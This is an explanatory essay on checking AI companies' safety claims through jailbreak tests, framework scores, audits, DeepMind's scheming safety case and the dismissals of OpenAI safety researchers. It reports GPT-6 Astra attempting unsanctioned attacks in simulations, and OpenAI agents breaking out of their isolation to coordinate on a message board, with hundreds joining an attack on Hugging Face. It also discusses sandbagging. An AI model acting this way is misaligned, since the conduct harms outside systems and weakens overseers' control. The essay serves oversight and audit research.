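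Davies attributes the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards, not to models becoming more intelligent. Data from a public competition support this, since a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A laboratory's next model may therefore be more capable without being better protected.

Users can cheaply remove the safeguards from models that anyone can download, and the developer can't repair the copies already in circulation. A promise to fix faults after release is therefore worth much less for such a model than for one that runs only on the company's own computers.

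More recent tests still show large differences. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the AISI team had defeated the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The seven-hour figure in the earlier comparison concerned biology, so the slightly shorter time here doesn't show that safeguards had weakened.

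In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of attacking four AI models. It tested them under identical conditions on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either that would cost less than an estimated $14,000. They defeated Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost of defeating the four models varied more than a hundredfold.

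The $14,000 figure reflects how far the testers searched, and a more expensive attack may well exist. That cost might stop a lone amateur but would be unlikely to stop a government or a rich criminal group. Still, two competitors had much stronger safeguards in the same month, so Grok's and Gemini's developers would struggle to argue that nothing better was feasible.

Published results also go out of date. According to The New York Times, AISI tells companies what it finds, and they try to fix the problem and report back. An attack that worked in May might fail in December, although a new one might succeed.

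### Tests with the safeguards switched off

Some of AISI's most alarming results come from tests with safeguards turned off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models found a way in. The testers warn that the results do not reflect performance where safeguards are active, as in public products.

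The test measures what the models can do with OpenAI's safeguards switched off, which matters if someone defeats the safeguards or steals a model. It doesn't test the safeguards themselves, so it would be wrong to count the result as a safeguard failure.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), a related test of what a model does unprompted, reports that GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The testers simulated every action and again turned off the software that should block such behaviour. The result makes it more important that this software works, but checking whether it does would require running the same scenarios with it switched on.

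Capability tests can help outsiders check a commitment. Laboratories often promise to add stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. If an outside test shows that a model can do these things, people can start asking for the promised safeguards.

### Scores for safety frameworks

AI companies set out their safety commitments in documents called safety frameworks. Anyone can check whether a company has published one, but judging what it commits the company to do is harder. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They did this work for SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management.

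Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion:

| Part of the framework | Median company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
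| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

These scores date from December 2025, and companies revise their frameworks, so the order may have changed.

The scores measure what companies have promised, not whether they keep those promises. A company with a short, weak framework could follow it fully and still score 8%. The standard is also demanding because it borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. It comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who is one of the scorers. The combined score of 54% is a fairer comparison, because at least one AI company has already made each commitment it counts.

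Most of the frameworks are hard for outsiders to check on major decisions, including whether to pause development, because they use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Several measure their risk relative to competitors', so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its framework.

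Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why. Outsiders can detect such changes by saving each version and comparing it with the next, much as researchers had to save Facebook's political ads before they disappeared from the archive. A revision may be sensible, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a retreat if the company doesn't publish a list of changes.

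California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law may even encourage vague wording, because a promise to act "as appropriate" is hard to violate.

### Promises to governments and missing reports

Starting in 2023, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the companies' compliance using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

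The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero. A zero means that a company had published nothing that earned credit. It may still have protected its weights, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. The study is better evidence of what companies disclose than of what they do, and the two differ most for commitments that outsiders cannot observe.

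At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Twenty companies eventually signed, and outsiders can easily check whether each has published a framework. Stelling and colleagues counted only 12 published frameworks at the end of 2025, so eight signatories had apparently still not produced one.

A company can also publish a safety framework that covers none of its current models. xAI, the developer of Grok, met the Seoul deadline with a draft that applied only to future models it had not yet begun developing. xAI said it would finish the framework within three months, missed that deadline in May 2025, and published the final version in August.

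Safety reports on individual models lead to more disputes because companies and critics disagree about when one is due. In March 2025, Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing a safety report. It said the release was experimental, and published a short report in April. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had undergone safety checks, including some by outside testers.

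OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without the usual report and said that none was needed because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google and OpenAI were both arguing that their releases didn't meet the condition that would have required a report. Google's defence is weak, because calling a release experimental doesn't reduce the risk to the people using it. OpenAI's is more reasonable in principle, since a minor update may not need a full report, but outsiders can judge it only if the company has said beforehand what makes a model "frontier".

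### From failed consumer features to laboratory promises

Outside testers have found many consumer safeguards that don't work, including 51 of the 86 features tested on four social platforms. This gives some reason to suspect that AI laboratories break about as many of the promises that nobody can check, because the incentives are similar. A company gets credit for a safety promise when it makes it, but has to do the work of keeping it later.

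Anthropic's announcement shows some of these pressures. It came as the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. Other news may have moved the price, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. Penalties for breaking a safety promise are also small. A $1 million fine would mean little to a company that had just raised $81 billion on the stock market.

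Internal commitments also go without the corrections that outside tests prompt. TikTok removed some harmful search suggestions after researchers reported them, and AI companies repair safeguards after AISI defeats them. If a laboratory's staff started using a new model on the tenth day of a 14-day wait, no outsider would be able to report it to the company.

A 14-day wait is more like Instagram's private-by-default setting, which passed, than like an insult filter, which has to judge language. Managers can keep to the wait without solving a technical problem, provided they have decided what it covers.

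Laboratories may also put more effort into preventing a catastrophe than into a parental alert, and different people usually do the work. OpenAI's record in 2026 fits this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July tests, while the parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens failed to arrive in many of the tests that followed. The alerts would have been a poor guide to OpenAI's protection against weapons requests, and vice versa. Grok did badly on both kinds of safeguard, with sexualised images in January and weak misuse safeguards in July, but a handful of companies is too few to show how closely the two are related.

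The 59% failure rate would not apply to promises about training schedules even if the two cases were more alike, because it depends on which features the testers chose, and testers tend to choose features they already suspect of failing. Companies also differ so much that an industry average is a poor guide to any one of them.

A small calculation shows what the consumer record could change. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that a laboratory will really delay its next training run, and that a laboratory that delays will always announce it. How much the announcement should raise that 60% depends on how often a laboratory that isn't really delaying would announce a delay anyway:

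| Chance of an announcement without a real delay | Probability of a real delay after the announcement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 94% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 60% |

All these figures are invented. In the last row, the announcement is worthless as evidence, because the company would have made it either way.

Most failures of consumer safety features are weak evidence about whether a company is telling the truth about its own conduct. A company can sincerely but wrongly believe that its content filter works, but it can't be mistaken in the same way about whether it has started training a model, so a false statement about that would be a lie or at least very careless. A company's record of misleading people about its own conduct is more relevant. For example, Meta's effort to make scam ads "not findable" for regulators is a reason to doubt Meta's unverified promises, but it is little reason to doubt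 Anthropic's.

The record of safety features in consumer products justifies doubt about internal commitments that depend on difficult technology. If a laboratory says that its software monitors how staff and AI models behave inside the company, outsiders should expect gaps like those in the public products, because both have to recognise harmful behaviour in unfamiliar forms. For a simple promise about dates, it matters more who could confirm it. Ortutay reports that the nonprofit METR used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with staff to estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. An evaluator with similar access could compare when a model was finished with when researchers first used it to develop the next one.

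## Audits with inside access to AI companies

An auditor checking a promise such as Anthropic's 14-day wait needs dated records of who used the new model, and some assurance that nobody has altered them. Other commitments that outsiders can't observe leave different records inside the company:

| Question | What an auditor needs to see | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Are the tested safeguards on for ordinary users? | The production system's settings, checked against samples of its answers | The company can change the settings the next day |
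| Does monitoring catch dangerous use? | Alerts, what staff did about them, and a sample of conversations that raised no alert | The sample may be too small to include rare failures |
| Could someone steal a model? | Lists of who has access, and the results of attempted break-ins | Another copy may sit on a less secure system |
| Did managers follow the release rules? | Dated decision records and interviews with staff | Someone may have written the record afterwards |
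| Does the company have undisclosed models? | Records of what its chips were doing | Some chips may be missing from the records |

An auditor can check whether a company's listed projects account for all its computing capacity. In an invented example, a company has 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days, and its listed projects used 8.1 million. The auditor would ask what happened to the other 900,000 chip-days, which would be enough to run 30,000 chips for 30 days. Some chips might have been idle or broken. Brundage and colleagues call this compute accounting and warn that it is technically difficult, so auditors on shorter engagements will probably have to trust the company's figures.

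A good audit result for one product can be weak evidence about the company as a whole. A developer has many versions of its models at once, including internal ones with broader permissions, and the same model behaves differently when its instructions, filters or tools change. A company might also protect its public interface well but store the model carelessly, so that a thief could copy it and run it without the filters the auditor tested.

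### Why a model's answers are not enough

Stephen Casper and colleagues made the general argument for inside access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They want auditors to have white-box access to a model's weights and internal calculations, and what they call outside-the-box access to materials such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

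White-box access makes it easier to find failures. A black-box tester who wants a model to give weapons instructions has to guess which wording will work. A tester with the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the chance of a harmful answer, and keep making the changes that raise it. If this search finds nothing, that is better evidence of safety than a series of failed guesses. The tester can also train the model further on a few examples, which sometimes brings back abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

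Auditors can check a claim about what a chatbot tells teenagers by testing the product, since that is what teenagers use. To check a claim about what could happen if someone stole the model, auditors need access to the weights, because the thief would have them too.

Special access can spoil a test. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. To learn whether the company would notice, a tester has to look like an ordinary customer, which an auditor can't do if the company has exempted their account from its usual limits.

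White-box methods also have limits. More access helps researchers search for dangerous abilities, but they can't yet inspect a model's weights and certify that it has none. These replies are reasons to combine black-box testing with inside access, not to treat black-box testing as sufficient, so they are compatible with what Casper and colleagues argue.

Companies' main objection to inside access is that auditors could leak valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on company premises, or through an interface that lets them run calculations on a model without copying it.

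### Four levels of assurance

Access alone doesn't tell readers how much to trust an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four levels of assurance, with rough cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Level | Length and cost | Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
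| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
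| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, chip inspections and surprise visits | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in whether an auditor can catch fraud as well as mistakes. An auditor at the first two levels can catch a company that is sloppy or has misunderstood its own system, but has to assume that the company isn't lying. At level 1, an auditor checking the 14-day wait would mostly rely on the company's word. At level 2, the auditor could read usage logs and interview researchers, and would probably notice if a team had forgotten the rule. The auditor would need level 3 access to have a good chance of catching managers who were hiding a breach.

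In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They recommended it as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. With enough investment, they thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to be wary of their enthusiasm, but they say plainly in the table how little the cheaper audits can establish.

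### DeepMind's safety case on scheming

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one about scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The company argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model released in 2025, lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming.

The argument has two steps:

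1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
2. Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

If both steps are right, the conclusion follows, because lacking either ability would be enough to prevent the harm.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of DeepMind's safety case conducted as if a release depended on it. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They worked from public documents, including the safety case, DeepMind's safety framework and its published summary of the model. DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft. This was not an inside audit, but the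 gaps the reviewers found are a good guide to what an inside auditor should ask for.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it purely as research. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so they chose their own definition: more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. It also did not specify whether the model came with tools and long-term memory, which staff would use it, or how anyone would oversee them. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail, so "internal deployment" could mean use by one research team or by much of the company.

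The reviewers also challenged the first step with two accidents, neither of which involved stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, and the safety case is about deliberate harm, not accidents. But the CrowdStrike example is still a problem for DeepMind, because if a careless update can get past ordinary checks and do that much damage, a deliberate one might not need exceptional stealth either.

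The reviewers' most general doubt concerns the second step, because the tests show how Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved on particular tasks, while the safety case needs to show that it lacks an ability altogether. A model could also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. The reviewers considered the results moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack such stealth in real use. They concluded that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot by themselves support a high-stakes release decision. Companies would also need to supply evidence about how they develop and oversee the model, as aircraft and medical device makers do for their products.

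This conclusion relies partly on earlier work by Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers. The reviewers also fault DeepMind for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging, a standard that probably nobody could meet because there is no established way to prove this. Their criticism of the missing definitions is stronger, since DeepMind could have supplied them without new science. Barrett and colleagues say that the gaps reflect the state of the field. They also praise DeepMind for publishing its argument, which exposed it to a kind of criticism that companies avoid if they publish no safety case.

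### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

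The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They interviewed nine staff members and read records that no outsider could have obtained, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that their understanding of the incident "shifted greatly" once they had fuller data (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

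An auditor who depends on the company for data needs a way to tell whether any is missing. METR took 100 random messages from the message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It estimated from this that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This is a good check for accidental gaps but a weaker one for deliberate omission, because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the message board.

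OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using such message boards since May. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. Yet Jackson and Ford report that an OpenAI team had noticed message board activity in late May, and that the company missed further warnings before the attack. The investigators therefore explained the agents' behaviour in detail but could not judge whether OpenAI's monitoring had worked properly.

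METR had earlier said that a thorough investigation would need to include running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents, according to the technology news site The Decoder. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed staff but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted. Their remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

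OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stated at the top that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Other auditors should copy this practice, because it lets a company protect its secrets while telling readers whether the redactions matter.

### Money, access and the OpenAI dismissals

METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the transcripts. It also needed future access to companies. METR acknowledges that it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

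Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. They say staff who move between auditors and AI companies should wait before auditing a former employer. They also say that payment should never depend on the audit's result and that auditors should avoid relying on one client for much of their income. In other industries, the warning level is often 10% or 15% of a firm's fees coming from one client, but they think the limit may have to be higher for AI audits because there are so few frontier AI companies.

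Critics of the paid audits under the Digital Services Act have pointed out that even a fixed fee gives an auditor a reason to please the company that will choose next year's auditor. At level 3 and above, Brundage and colleagues would therefore require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could collect fees from the industry and pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend neither arrangement yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

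Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

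The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that Korbak made every effort to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni had been working with outsiders on an industry commitment to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked for that access to be removed, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

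*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct by the three fired safety team members but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. Korbak says he got his explanation verbally, so there may be no document that would settle the matter. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules said at the time.

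The dismissals could weaken future audits even if OpenAI's account is correct, because employees who don't know which conversations with evaluators are allowed have a good reason to say as little as possible. The letter asks OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organisations and to honour chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.

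### What European and Californian law require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have independent evaluators assess their most capable models, including after release. But the code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already judged safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter, because Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on such evaluations. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. They still have to comply with the Act but can show this another way.

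California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework but does not require an audit. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they follow the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. When they release a new model, they must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing its catastrophic risks.

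The rule on false statements lets the state act if a company lies about its internal conduct, but someone first has to discover the lie. SB 53 helps by protecting certain safety employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to responsible people within the company. It does not protect them for telling an outside evaluator. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, so a false claim about parental alerts would fall under ordinary consumer law.

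According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, bills before the US Congress would go further, and one draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that the US ban on producing child sexual abuse images also applies to AI developers, so they test substitute concepts or avoid the subject. An auditor who read all of a company's records would therefore find no direct test of the safeguard against generating these images. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let vetted institutions run such tests, as the British government has proposed.

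### Secrecy, cost and false reassurance

Companies have good reasons to keep some information from auditors. Thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and an auditor who works for several rivals could carry ideas between them. On-site work, monitored computers and legal penalties for leaks reduce these risks. A company can also publish a summary and give the full report to its board or a regulator, but then the public has to trust whoever reads the full report, as parents apparently will with the confidential audits of Meta.

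Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, though a $1 million audit could be a serious burden for a small developer. Time and skilled people are harder to find. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four months of one person's work and covered a single argument about a single model. Companies now release models so often that such an audit could easily finish after the next model is out.

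The greatest danger is that people will trust an audit too much. Accountants have long struggled with customers and investors who assume that a clean audit rules out fraud. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after its auditors approved its accounts. A level 1 audit of one chatbot could create the same false confidence if the company advertised it as proof that its AI was safe.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its level, its scope and anything the auditor could not examine. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count that against it. An audit's conclusions would lapse once the company significantly changed the system, so it could not keep citing a favourable report on a model or safeguards it no longer used.
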